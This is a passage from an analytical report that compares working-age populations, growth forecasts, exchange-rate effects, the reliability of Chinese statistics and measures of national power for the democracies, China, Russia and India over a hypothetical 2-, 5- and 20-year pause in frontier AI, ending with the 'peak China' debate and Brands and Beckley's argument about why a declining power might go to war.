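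One or two years of zero net migration would make little difference to a US working-age population of more than 220 million, but two decades would. The Congressional Budget Office expects net immigration to average 1.2 million a year in the long run. If four fifths of those people are of working age, 20 years of zero net migration would leave the United States with about 19 million, or 8 per cent, fewer potential workers. Its working-age population would shrink by about 5 per cent over that period instead of growing by 3 per cent, while China's would still shrink by about 19 per cent.

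### Adding up the blocs

The next table compares ten democracies with China and Russia and lists India separately. The ten are the six rich democracies in the previous table plus the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Sweden. The 2040 figures for the ten democracies and Russia are straight-line estimates between the 2030 and 2050 figures.

| People aged 15–64 (millions) | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
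| Ten rich democracies | 551 | 535 | 520 |
| China and Russia | 1,064 | 946 | 828 |
| India | 1,053 | 1,118 | 1,134 |
| World | 5,605 | 5,916 | 6,117 |

The working-age population of the ten democracies is projected to fall by 7 per cent between 2023 and 2050, and that of China and Russia by 23 per cent. Including Taiwan and the rest of the European Union would add about 160 million people and steepen the democracies' decline, probably to about 9 per cent. EnergyAI's *OPEC World Oil Outlook 2025 (WOO 2025)* projects that the whole OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, will lose 56 million people of working age between 2024 and 2050, compared with 252 million for China and Russia.

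India's classification again matters more than any trend. If India counts as a democracy, the democracies have 1.4 times as many working-age people as China and Russia today and twice as many in 2050. If it counts as an autocracy, as in V-Dem's classification, the ten democracies have about 27 working-age people for every 100 in China, Russia and India. That ratio is almost the same in 2050 because India's growth makes up for most of China's decline.

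The ten rich democracies' share of the world's working-age population falls from about 10.5 per cent today to 8.5 per cent in 2050, and China's falls from 18.5 to 12 per cent. Most of the growth is in Africa, which adds 692 million people of working age. Few African countries play much part in building AI, so this growth matters more for the regime totals in the previous section than for a contest over AI. In 2050 China still has over 40 per cent more people of working age than the ten democracies combined.

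### What can offset a shrinking workforce

The number of workers can hold steady or rise even when the working-age population shrinks. Japan's working-age population fell by about 16 per cent between 2000 and 2023, but the number of people in work rose slightly because more women and older people took jobs. China could do the same to some extent. Its retirement ages have been among the lowest in the world, and in 2025 the government began raising them over 15 years, from 60 to 63 for men and from 50 to 55 or from 55 to 58 for women.

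About 100 million people in China are between 60 and 64. If another tenth of them worked, China would gain 10 million workers, about as many people as its 16-to-59 population lost in the last 18 months. But the gain would come only once, and Zhai and Lee point out that a larger share of adults already works or seeks work in China than in Japan or South Korea.

More schooling is probably a larger offset. The people now retiring in China grew up when few went beyond primary or lower secondary school, and much better educated people are replacing them. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026), 272 million people have a university or junior college education, up from 218 million at the 2020 census. Zhai and Lee assume that human capital, meaning the skills of the average worker, will keep growing by 0.95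 per cent a year. They calculate that this would cancel the effect of a shrinking labour force until 2050.

That calculation may be too favourable to China. It uses the UN's 2022 projections and depends on gains from education continuing at the present rate for nearly three decades. Degrees also add to output only if graduates find work that uses them, and older workers may be slower to adopt new skills and technology. Zhai and Lee cite a 2017 IMF estimate that the ageing of China's workforce would lower annual growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that does not come from more labour or capital) by 0.3 percentage points. Ageing democracies face the same problem, and countries such as Japan and South Korea, where most young people already go on to higher education, have less to gain from further schooling.

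Migration from the countryside has also raised output in China, because a worker usually produces more in a factory or an office than on a small farm. Agriculture employs roughly a fifth of Chinese workers but produces only 6.7 per cent of output, so further migration could still add to growth. But its contribution is weakening. The urban population grew by about 10 million in 2025, while the National Bureau of Statistics of China reports that the number of migrant workers rose by just 0.5 per cent. Many of the remaining farmers are older and less likely to move.

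Automation can replace some of the missing workers. Chinese factories produced 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, 28 per cent more than the year before. Japan, South Korea and Germany also use robots heavily, so automation does not clearly favour either side. Companies could still install robots and use existing AI models during a pause in frontier AI. But the pause would delay more capable models that might replace workers on a large scale, so the number of human workers would matter for longer.

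### The effect over 2, 5 and 20 years

The effect of population change during a pause can be estimated by comparing the ratio of the two sides' working-age populations at the end of 2026 with the ratio 2, 5 and 20 years later. A plus sign means a gain for the side named first. The figures come from UN projections, interpolated linearly between published years, and do not account for any of the offsets.

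| Ratio of working-age populations | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to China | +0.7% | +2.4% | +27% |
| Ten democracies to China and Russia | +0.1% | +0.8% | +16% |
| Ten democracies and India to China and Russia | +1.7% | +4.7% | +30% |
| Ten democracies to China, Russia and India | −1.1% | −2.4% | −1.8% |

Demography hardly matters over a two-year pause. Over five years, the workforce of the ten democracies grows by less than 1 per cent relative to that of China and Russia, and five years of zero net migration to the United States would cancel that gain. A government worried about the balance of workforces during a short pause could do more about it through immigration policy than by shortening the pause.

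Over a 20-year pause, China's working-age population would fall by 19 per cent and that of the ten democracies by 5 per cent. This difference favours the democracies unless India is counted against them, but schooling could remove most of the advantage. If the skills of the average Chinese worker grew by 0.95 per cent a year, they would be 21 per cent higher after 20 years, and China's total supply of skilled labour would be only about 2 per cent below its present level. The democracies would need to raise their own workers' skills by about 3 per cent over the same period to keep pace.

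## Projections of economic growth

China's workforce is shrinking, but its economy still grows about twice as fast as America's because its workers have more equipment each year and use it better. Whether China gains economic weight during a long pause depends mainly on how long that faster growth continues. Published forecasts of when China's economy will become the world's largest at market exchange rates have ranged from 2028 to never.

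### Growth accounting

Economists often describe a country's output with a production function:

Y = A × K^α × (h × L)^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is the stock of capital such as buildings, machines and roads, L is the number of workers, and h is the skill of the average worker. A is total factor productivity, which rises with better technology and management, for example. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital and usually lies between a third and a half. For small changes, the equation becomes a sum of growth rates:

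growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × (growth of h + growth of L)

Economists calculate productivity growth by subtracting the estimated contributions of capital, skills and labour from estimated output growth. Any error in those estimates therefore carries over into the productivity figure.

A country that relies on investment for growth will slow down even if it keeps investing the same share of its output. Suppose its capital stock is worth three years of output, it invests 43 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year. Its capital grows by 43 ÷ 3 − 5, or about 9 per cent a year. When the capital stock reaches four years of output, the same investment rate increases capital by just under 6 per cent a year, because investment is smaller relative to the capital stock and more of it goes to replacing worn-out capital. If the country then cuts investment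 to 33 per cent of output, capital growth falls to 3.25 per cent a year.

If α is 0.5, capital growth of 3.25 per cent adds about 1.6 percentage points to output growth. If productivity grows by 1 per cent, skills grow by 0.5 per cent, and the workforce shrinks by 0.8 per cent, output grows by 1 + 1.6 − 0.15, or about 2.5 per cent a year.

### Rajah and Leng's projection for China

That is also the central result of the Lowy Institute's *Revising down the rise of China* (2022), in which Roland Rajah and Alyssa Leng apply growth accounting to China and estimate that capital accumulation produced three quarters of its growth in the preceding decade. Their model treats housing, public infrastructure and business capital separately because business investment raises output more than the other two.

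| Input | At the time of the study | Assumption to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Already shrinking | Shrinks by 0.8% a year |
| Housing investment | 14% of GDP at its peak | Falls to 4% by 2050 |
| Public investment | 16% of GDP | Falls to 8% by 2030 |
| All investment | 43% of GDP | 33% on average |
| Productivity growth | 1.3% a year | 1% a year on average |

Housing investment falls because the urban population grows more slowly, and Rajah and Leng expect that population to start shrinking in the 2040s. They assume that, from 2030, businesses make up for half of the fall in housing investment. Public investment falls because China already has so much infrastructure. At the current rate of investment, public capital per worker would be about 50 per cent higher by 2040 than in most rich countries.

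Rajah and Leng assume that China's productivity growth will slow as it did in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other East Asian economies that grew rich quickly. Productivity growth in those economies slowed by about 30 per cent over the three decades after they reached China's present stage of development. Rajah and Leng consider their assumption generous because it leaves out the effect of losing access to Western technology, which could lower growth by another 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year.

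Projected annual growth is about 3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2040, with an average of 2.5 per cent until 2050. The projection does not assume a financial crisis or serious policy failure.

Most of the 20 studies that Rajah and Leng reviewed expected China's economy to grow by around 5 per cent a year or more until 2030 and about 3.5 to 4 per cent until 2050. Writers on geopolitics often assumed 5 to 6 per cent. Rajah and Leng argue that these forecasts either ignore how much past growth depended on investment or assume too much productivity growth. They calculate that China could average 5 per cent only if productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year for decades, a pace it last reached before the 2008 financial crisis, and if business investment and education also did better than in their main projection.

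The main counterargument is that China is still much poorer than the United States and has plenty left to copy. Brookings' *Peak China* cites the economist Martin Wolf's point that growth in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not slow dramatically when they passed China's current income level. But the workforces of South Korea and Taiwan were growing by about 1.5 per cent a year at that stage, while China's is shrinking. This difference would take more than a percentage point off growth. It does not explain the whole gap between 2.5 and 5 per cent, so much depends on whether Chinese policy lets capital move to more productive firms.

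### How China has grown since

China's official growth rate was 3 per cent in 2022, when pandemic lockdowns held back the economy, and about 5 per cent in each of the next three years. Including the rebound of 2021, growth averaged about 5.3 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025. Rajah and Leng projected an average of 3.4 to 4 per cent for 2020 to 2035. For that projection to hold, growth would have to average between 2.5 and 3.4 per cent from 2026 to 2035.

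The IMF's forecasts are somewhat higher than Rajah and Leng's. In July 2026 it expected China to grow by 4.6 per cent in 2026 and 4.1 per cent in 2027, according to Newsquawk's *IMF*, a summary of the forecasts. The October figures imply slightly less, about 4.4 and 4 per cent. They also imply that China will grow about 2.1 percentage points faster than the United States in 2026 and 1.5 points faster in 2031. If the United States grows by 1.8 per cent in 2030, China will grow by about 3.4 per cent, compared with Rajah and Leng's 3 per cent.

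China has therefore done better than they expected, but partly through the kinds of growth they thought could not last. The IMF attributed its July forecast to early spending on public infrastructure and a surge in high-tech manufacturing and exports, while consumption remained weak (Robinson, *IMF reports China's economy promising*, 2026). It expects a slowdown because of the housing slump, a declining labour force, falling returns on investment and slower productivity growth (The Star, *IMF cuts China 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.4%*, 2026), which are much the same reasons they gave.

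### India and the other large economies

The IMF's October 2026 outlook forecasts world growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027. *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* (耿 and 刘, 2026) reports forecasts of 2.3 per cent for the United States in both years, and of 1.1 per cent in 2026 and 1.2 per cent in 2027 for the euro area. Part of the forecast US growth comes from technology investment, which a pause could reduce.

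The IMF expects the economies of some autocracies to shrink in 2026 because war in the Middle East has disrupted Gulf oil exports. It forecasts a contraction of 3.3 per cent in Saudi Arabia and more than 10 per cent each in Kuwait and Qatar.

The next table gives each economy as a percentage of the American one, using the IMF's October 2026 figures.

| Economy | Market rates, 2026 | 2031 | PPP, 2026 | 2031 |
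|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 66 | 71 | 136 | 148 |
| India | 12 | 17 | 59 | 75 |
| Germany | 17 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| Japan | 13 | 13 | 22 | 21 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| France | 11 | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| South Korea | 7 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Russia | 9 | 7 | 23 | 22 |

India is growing fastest. Newsquawk reports that the IMF's July forecasts put its growth at 6.4 per cent in 2026 and 6.7 per cent in 2027. But India's economy is still small at market exchange rates, so it adds only 2.7 trillion dollars of annual output by 2031, compared with 7 trillion for China and 7.3 trillion for the United States. At PPP, India adds 10.6 trillion dollars, more than the United States.

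Germany, France and Japan grow more slowly than the United States, so the democracies' combined output depends increasingly on the United States and, for those who count it as a democracy, India. South Korea does better at market exchange rates. 耿 and 刘 report that the economies doing best in 2026 have both a resilient energy supply and close ties to the AI hardware supply chain.

### When China might overtake the United States

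If one economy is a fraction R of another and gains on it by a constant rate g each year, the number of years until they are equal is:

T = ln(1 ÷ R) ÷ ln(1 + g)

In April 2026, the IMF projected that China's GDP at market exchange rates would rise from 64 per cent of US GDP in 2026 to 70 per cent in 2031, according to figures reproduced by NewsX. This is a relative gain of 1.8 per cent a year. At that pace, China's GDP would match that of the US around 2050.

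In the October figures, China's economy is 66.0 per cent of the size of the American economy in 2026 (21.5 trillion dollars against 32.6 trillion) and 71.5 per cent in 2031 (28.6 trillion against 40.0 trillion). China now starts closer, but the ratio rises by only 1.6 per cent a year, so T is 26 years and China would catch up around 2052. In dollars, the gap widens slightly over the five years, from 11.1 to 11.4 trillion, because the American economy is so much larger to begin with.

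The date at which China would overtake the United States is very sensitive to the growth rates. If China gained 1 per cent a year on the United States, it would overtake in 2068, and if it gained 3 per cent, in 2040. The formula also assumes that the gain stays constant, although the IMF expects China's growth lead to shrink. If Chinese growth falls steadily from 4 per cent in 2027 to 3 per cent in 2030 and 2 per cent in 2040, as on Rajah and Leng's path, and the United States grows by 2 per cent a year, China would reach about 73 per cent of American output around 2040, then stop gaining and never overtake at constant relative prices.

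Other long-range forecasters are more optimistic about China:

- Cebr's *World Economic League Table*, from a London consultancy, expects China to overtake the United States by 2045. The 2026 edition brings the date forward because Cebr has become gloomier about the American economy, without seeing much structural improvement in China's. It also expects India to pass Germany by 2029 and to become the world's largest economy by the end of the century.
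- Goldman Sachs, in *The Path to 2075* (2022), put the overtaking at around 2035, roughly a decade later than it had forecast in 2011.
- The OECD's 2023 long-term scenarios show growth in its member states and the G20 economies falling from about 3 per cent a year to 1.7 per cent by 2060, mainly because the large emerging economies slow down.

Cebr and the IMF both put China's economy at about 70 per cent of the size of America's in 2030, but they disagree about what happens next. Cebr forecasts that China will gain 3.5 per cent a year on the United States in the early 2030s, more than twice the pace that the IMF forecasts for the preceding years. Such an acceleration would probably require a large rise in the yuan, since few forecasters expect China's real growth to speed up again.

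### Exchange rates and falling prices

The ratio of China's output to America's at market exchange rates equals the ratio at purchasing power parity (PPP) multiplied by China's relative price level. This price level is what goods that cost one dollar in the United States would cost in China, converted to dollars at the market rate.

| | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's output relative to America's, PPP | 124% | 136% | 148% |
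| China's price level relative to America's | 62% | 48% | 48% |
| China's output relative to America's, market rates | 77% | 66% | 71% |

Between 2021 and 2026, China's output rose by 10 per cent relative to America's at PPP but fell by 14 per cent at market exchange rates. China's real output grew faster than America's, but its relative dollar value fell because American prices rose by about a fifth while Chinese prices, converted into dollars, fell by about 5 per cent. The yuan was weaker than in 2021 for most of the period, and China also had deflation from 2023.

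Deflation can cause a country with faster real growth to lose ground when GDP is compared at market exchange rates. If China's real output grows by 5 per cent while its prices fall by 1 per cent, its GDP in yuan rises by about 4 per cent. If America's real output grows by 2.3 per cent and its prices rise by 3 per cent, its GDP in dollars rises by 5.4 per cent. With an unchanged exchange rate, China's GDP would fall by more than 1 per cent relative to America's, even though its real growth was more than twice as fast.

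The IMF assumes, rather than predicts, that real effective exchange rates will stay at their August 2026 level. These rates measure a currency's value against those of its trading partners, adjusted for inflation. China's relative price level therefore hardly changes in the IMF's forecast. If it returned by 2031 to its 2021 level, China's GDP would be about 92 per cent of America's that year and would overtake it in the mid-2030s.

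Prices usually rise as countries become richer, which is some reason to expect China's relative price level to rise, and Rajah and Leng built this into their main projection. But the same reasoning applied in 2021, and China's relative price level fell by more than a fifth over the next five years. Cebr expects China's push for industrial self-sufficiency to keep holding prices down.

Since 2021, China's ability to pay for imported chips and chipmaking machines, which depends on market exchange rates, has fallen relative to that of the United States. Over the same period, China has caught up in what it can do with its own engineers and builders, which PPP reflects better.

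### The forecasters' record

In December 2020 Cebr forecast that China's economy would overtake that of the United States in 2028, five years earlier than it had expected, because China had come through the first year of the pandemic better. Cebr changed the date to 2030 a year later and to 2036 a year after that. The IMF now expects China's GDP to be about 68 per cent of America's in 2028.

Cebr forecast that China's economy would grow by an average of 5.7 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, fairly close to the official figure of about 5.3 per cent. Its forecast for the United States was less accurate: it expected growth of 1.9 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and the economy grew by about 2.7 per cent. The overtaking date moved so far mainly because of prices and exchange rates, as the errors in the growth forecasts were too small to explain the shift.

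The IMF made a similar mistake. When Rajah and Leng wrote, it expected China's GDP to reach almost 90 per cent of America's by 2026. The actual figure is 66 per cent. If China's relative price level had stayed where it was in 2021, the figure would have been about 84 per cent. Roughly three quarters of the error therefore came from prices and exchange rates, and the rest from real growth.

Rajah and Leng underestimated China's real growth and overestimated the size of its economy in dollars. They expected China to become the largest economy at market exchange rates by about 2030. Even their alternative projection, which assumed constant relative prices, had China reaching 90 per cent of American output in the early 2030s.

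Pessimistic forecasts for China have also been wrong. Rajah and Leng recall that in 2014 the economists Lant Pritchett and Larry Summers predicted China's growth would slow to a little under 4 per cent a year, and possibly to 2 per cent, because very fast growth rarely lasts. Official growth averaged almost 6 per cent over the following decade.

Forecasts of GDP rankings in dollars can fail within months. 财联社's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六* (2026) reports that the IMF had expected India's economy to pass Japan's in 2025 but now expects this in 2027. The IMF also now expects Britain to pass Japan in 2027 rather than 2029, partly because of a weak yen. Cebr's latest edition forecasts that India will pass Japan in 2026, but the IMF's October estimate for that year still puts Japan ahead by almost $300 billion.

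This record suggests that five-year forecasts of real growth are useful, with errors of perhaps 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year for a large economy. Forecasts of when one economy will overtake another at market exchange rates deserve much less confidence. A 10 per cent rise in the yuan would increase China's relative size as much as six years of growth at the rates the IMF expects.

### The reliability of Chinese statistics

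All of these calculations use official Chinese figures. Local officials in China have long had reason to exaggerate growth, because high reported growth helped their careers, and outsiders have few ways to check the figures.

Satellite images offer an independent measure of economic growth, because people usually light more streets, homes and workplaces as an economy grows. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared growth in official GDP with growth in artificial light at night in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. He found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. Differences in economic structure, urbanisation or the quality of statistical offices did not explain this. He concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent.

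If an autocracy overstated its growth by 35 per cent, reported growth of 5 per cent would correspond to true growth of about 3.7 per cent. Ten years of such overstatement would make its economy look about 13 per cent larger than it is. But 35 per cent is an average over many autocracies and is weak evidence about any single one. For China, however, Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2017) used night lights to weight different economic indicators and found that growth may have been higher than the official figures.

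Studies of China's own records are more informative. Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song (2019) re-estimated the output of Chinese firms using tax data, which officials have less reason to inflate. They found that the national statistics office adequately corrected exaggeration by local officials until about 2008 but not afterwards, and that official figures overstated growth by nearly 2 percentage points a year in the period to 2016.

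Rhodium Group, an American research firm, makes a similar claim about recent years. It adds up consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and argues that nothing grew fast enough to offset the collapse in property construction. It estimates growth of about 1.5 per cent in 2023, between 2.4 and 2.8 per cent in 2024, and between 2.5 and 3 per cent in 2025, roughly half the official rate or less.

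Economists at the US Federal Reserve, however, built their own measure of Chinese economic activity from a range of indicators and concluded in 2025 that the official figures had not recently overstated growth. Strong exports and industrial production also make Rhodium's lowest estimates hard to accept. But prices have been falling, as they would if demand were weaker than the official figures suggest. The official growth figures were probably somewhat too high during the property slump, but there is no good basis for choosing a precise correction.

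If Rhodium is right, China's output is about 8 per cent smaller than reported, and its GDP at market exchange rates is about 61 per cent of America's instead of 66 per cent. China would also need about a century to catch up if its economy grew by 2.8 per cent a year and America's by 2.3 per cent. Forecasters who trust the official figures and those who trust Rhodium's therefore disagree more about the economic balance after a 20-year pause than about the balance today.

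### Relative output over 2, 5 and 20 years

The final table shows how relative output is forecast to change over two and five years from 2026, based on the IMF's October forecasts. A plus sign means a gain for the side named first. The ten democracies are the same rich countries as in the workforce comparison.

| Ratio of output | Market rates, 2 years | 5 years | PPP, 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
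| China to the United States | +2.3% | +8.3% | +3.6% | +8.7% |
| China and Russia to ten democracies | +0.8% | +5.3% | +3.8% | +8.9% |
| China and Russia to ten democracies and India | 0.0% | +2.9% | +1.4% | +2.4% |
| China, Russia and India to ten democracies | +2.5% | +9.8% | +5.6% | +14.4% |

Forecast economic growth favours the autocracies, even with the decline in China's workforce included, but their gains over two years are small. China's GDP at market exchange rates rose by 3.8 per cent relative to America's in 2026 alone, more than the IMF expects it to gain over the next two years together. A little over half of that rise came from faster real growth, and the rest from changes in the exchange rate and prices. Over five years the gains are noticeable, though counting India as a democracy removes about half of China and Russia's gain at market exchange rates and nearly three quarters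 of it at PPP.

Nobody can forecast economic growth over 20 years with much confidence. If China kept gaining 1.6 per cent a year on the United States, its output relative to America's would rise by 37 per cent. If China followed Rajah and Leng's path and the American economy grew by 2 per cent a year, the rise would be about 11 per cent, nearly all of it before the late 2030s. Cebr's forecast implies a rise of about 50 per cent.

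## Whether China's relative power has peaked

Since 2021, China's output has gained on America's at PPP but lost ground at market exchange rates. Both trends come up in the debate over "peak China", the claim that China is about as strong compared with its rivals as it will ever be. A long enough pause in frontier AI would give the democracies time to pull ahead if the claim is true, whereas delay helps China if it is false. Pei, in *Do Chinese Leaders and Elites Think Their Best Days Are Behind Them?*, complains that nobody has defined "peak China" precisely. The term can refer to China's growth rate, its output, its share of world output or its power relative to rivals, which do not all peak at the same time.

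### Four meanings of "peak"

China's growth rate has certainly peaked. Official growth reached about 14 per cent in 2007 and is now below 5 per cent, and a return to double digits is very unlikely.

China's output has not peaked. It fell by 0.5 per cent in dollar terms in 2023, according to CFR's *Tipped Power Balance*, although official real growth that year was 5.2 per cent. Output has since risen to a record, and the IMF expects it to keep growing.

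China's share of world output depends on the currency conversion. At market exchange rates it was a little over 18 per cent in 2021 and is about 17 per cent now. The IMF's growth forecasts imply that it will recover to almost 18 per cent by 2031 if relative prices stay the same. At PPP the share is about 20 per cent, its highest yet, but it could stop rising around 2030, when China's growth will have slowed to about 3.4 per cent, the same rate the IMF forecasts for the world in 2027. China would then still be gaining on the United States but losing share to faster-growing countries such as India.

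Power relative to rivals matters most for a pause. Measured by GDP at market exchange rates, China's best year so far against the United States was 2021. If the pace the IMF expects until 2031 continued, the ratio of China's GDP to that of the United States would pass its 2021 level in about 2036, but on Rajah and Leng's path it never would. The two forecasts for growth in 2030 differ by less than a percentage point, so nobody can yet say whether 2021 was the peak, even on this measure.

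### Gross, net and composite power

GDP includes the food, housing and medical care that a country's own people consume, and a government cannot spend that part of it on weapons or research. In his 2018 book *Unrivaled*, the political scientist Michael Beckley proposes a balance sheet that subtracts such costs from a country's resources. As H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains, he approximates the result by multiplying GDP by GDP per head:

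net power = GDP × (GDP ÷ population)

Net power is GDP multiplied by GDP per head. A poor country with a huge population can have a large GDP but little to spare, and its low GDP per head reduces its score. The ratio of two countries' net power is their relative output squared, divided by their relative population. China has about 4.1 times as many people as the United States and 1.36 times its output at PPP, so its net power is 1.36² ÷ 4.1, or 45 per cent of America's. At market exchange rates, China's output is 0.66 times America's, so its net power is 0.66² ÷ 4.1, or 11 per cent.

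The table applies the same formula to 2021 and to the IMF's forecasts for 2031.

| China as a percentage of the United States | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at PPP | 124 | 136 | 148 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 77 | 66 | 71 |
| Net power at PPP | 36 | 45 | 55 |
| Net power at market exchange rates | 14 | 11 | 13 |

Depending on the measure, China is either a third larger than the United States or about a ninth of its size. Whether it is gaining or losing ground depends on the exchange rate used, while the choice between gross and net power affects only how far ahead or behind it is. Beckley himself uses purchasing power parity (PPP), by which China's relative net power has risen by a quarter since 2021.

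Net power also tends to peak later than GDP. If China's output stayed the same while its population fell by 1 per cent, its net power would rise by 1 per cent, because output per person would rise. China's population is shrinking relative to America's, so its relative net power could keep rising for some years after its relative output stops growing. Beckley's measure supports his claim that the United States is still far ahead, but it is therefore poor evidence that China has peaked.

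Squaring output also roughly doubles any percentage error in it. If Rhodium Group is right that the Chinese economy is about 8 per cent smaller than official figures show, China's net power at PPP is 38 per cent of America's instead of 45.

Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, tested Beckley's measure against the older Composite Index of National Capabilities, which combines each country's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. The older index is a poor guide to modern power, since it shows China overtaking the United States in 1995. Beckley found that his own measure correctly classified the outcomes of 78 per cent of wars, compared with 70 per cent for the older index.

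But Moyer and colleagues also found cases where net power gives absurd results. Kuwait comes out 30 per cent stronger than Iraq in 1990, the year Iraq overran it. Singapore is roughly level with Turkey, whose armed forces are nearly ten times as large, and North Korea scores very low despite its nuclear weapons. These failures involve small rich states and a poor nuclear one, so they matter less for a comparison of the United States and China, but they show that wealth per head is an unreliable guide to military strength.

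Moyer and colleagues propose a composite of their own, the DiME index (for diplomacy, military and economy). A country's score is the average of its shares of five world totals:

- diplomatic representation abroad
- military spending
- nuclear weapons, on a logarithmic scale so that the first few count most
- GDP multiplied by GDP per head, at market exchange rates
- trade

In 2021 China had 8.5 per cent of world power on this index and the United States had 18.2 per cent. In the main forecast China is still behind in 2040, with 13.9 per cent to the United States' 14.7, but ahead in 2060, with 16.5 per cent to 12.6. Moyer and colleagues also ran 28 variations of this forecast. China overtakes the United States before 2060 in 26 of the 29 scenarios, usually in the early 2040s, and they conclude that it is "extremely likely" to do so.

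That conclusion is too strong. Twenty of the 28 variations change only military spending, trade, birth rates, nuclear stockpiles or the number of embassies, none of which affects the result much, so these twenty are close to being the same forecast. Economic growth matters far more, and the main forecast assumes that China grows 4.6 percentage points a year faster than the United States in the 2020s and 3 points faster in the 2030s, roughly twice the lead that the IMF's forecasts imply.

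In one of the three scenarios where China never overtakes the United States, its growth averages just over 3 per cent a year until 2040 and stays below 2 per cent afterwards. Moyer and colleagues call such scenarios extremely unlikely, but Rajah and Leng's central projection is for even slower Chinese growth. On current growth forecasts, China would probably gain on the United States in the DiME index for many years without clearly passing it by 2060.

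### Brands and Beckley's argument

The best-known case that China has peaked is also a warning about war. Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, summarise the argument of their book *Danger Zone*, which came out the following year. Hal Brands is a scholar of international affairs at Johns Hopkins University. Their argument has five premises:

1. China rose so fast because it had unusual advantages. It was nearly self-sufficient in food, water and energy, and had ten adults of working age for every person over 65. It also had friendly relations with the United States, access to foreign markets and a government willing to reform.
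2. Most of those advantages have gone. Water is scarce, China imports more food and energy than any other country, the workforce is ageing, debt exceeds 300 per cent of GDP, and Xi Jinping has put political control ahead of growth.
3. China's conduct has turned other countries against it. Japan, Australia and India are arming, and rich democracies are restricting Chinese technology companies.
4. China is nevertheless strong enough to have a real chance of winning a war in the western Pacific, and its chances will improve in the late 2020s as the American armed forces retire old ships and aircraft.
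5. An ambitious country that expects to decline takes more risks than one that expects to keep rising.

Brands and Beckley conclude that China will be strongly tempted to seize Taiwan before the early 2030s, while it still can.

The economic evidence for the second premise is uneven. Brands and Beckley cite figures from the Conference Board, an American research group, showing that total factor productivity fell by 1.3 per cent a year from 2008 to 2019. A year later, Rajah and Leng estimated that it was growing by 1.3 per cent a year. Brands and Beckley also suggested that true economic growth was closer to 2 per cent than to the official 6. Rhodium's recent estimates are not far from that, though economists at the Federal Reserve disagree. Growth has clearly slowed, but the "lost decade" of almost no growth that Brands and Beckley expected from China's debts has not happened so far, at least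 on the official figures.

The coalition in the third premise has also become less certain. Doshi's *Balancing a Bigger China* lists the strains on it since Donald Trump returned to office, including tariffs on allies, a threat to seize territory from a NATO member, and higher tariffs on India than on China.

### Why a declining power might fight

The fifth premise does not depend on China being unusually aggressive. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to each of them. One has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 0.2 from the fighting whether it wins or loses, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to it. If it waits, it can expect a settlement that reflects its strength at that time. It should wait if it expects to be stronger and get 0.6, but it does better to fight now if it expects to get only 0.2.

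By the same reasoning, a small decline is not enough to make war worthwhile. The state in the example has no reason to fight unless it expects its share to fall below 0.3. A quick change in the military balance over Taiwan might make a war with the United States worthwhile, but a gradual loss of economic weight over decades rarely would, since that war could be ruinous.

Beckley, in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, supports the theory with the histories of nearly a dozen great powers from the past 150 years. Each grew by at least 3.5 per cent a year for a decade or more, then saw its average growth fall by at least half over the next decade. He finds that none quietly accepted slower growth. When American growth slowed in the late nineteenth century, the United States built a large navy, fought Spain and took the Philippines. Russia sent about 170,000 soldiers into Manchuria and Korea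 around 1900. France carried out a dozen military interventions in its former African colonies after its post-war boom ended in the 1970s.

China is a borderline case under Beckley's definition. Its official growth averaged about 9.6 per cent a year from 2006 to 2015 and about 5.4 per cent from 2016 to 2025, a fall of 44 per cent. Using Rhodium's estimates for the last three years lowers the second average to about 4.6 per cent and increases the fall to just over half.

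The examples also vary widely in how violent they were. When Japan's rapid growth ended in the 1970s, it responded by investing heavily abroad, buying property and companies, and expanding its navy and air force, but it attacked no one. Beckley counts this as expansion. It is unsurprising that every case fits a definition broad enough to include both buying foreign companies and conquering Manchuria.

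Beckley's account of when expansion turns violent is more informative. *The Dangers of Peak China* (Beckley 2023), like his longer paper, argues that the risk is greatest when the government is closely tied to big industrial firms and foreign markets are closing. All five such states in his sample used military force: imperial Russia, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia. China has a state-led economy and faces growing trade barriers. But five cases is a small sample, and most of these governments had other reasons for aggression, such as Nazi ideology.

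Brands and Beckley rely most on the examples of Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. In 1914 Russia was adding 470,000 men to its army and shortening the time it needed to mobilise, and German generals expected to be hopelessly outmatched within two or three years. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil while building a navy that Japan could never equal. Japan acted while it still had a temporary advantage in the Pacific.

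Critics object to both cases. Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022) argues that *Danger Zone* treats one explanation of these wars as established fact, although many other explanations have little or nothing to do with fear of decline. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, quoted by Moyer and colleagues, found that declining powers usually behave much like other powers and are more likely to threaten force than to use it.

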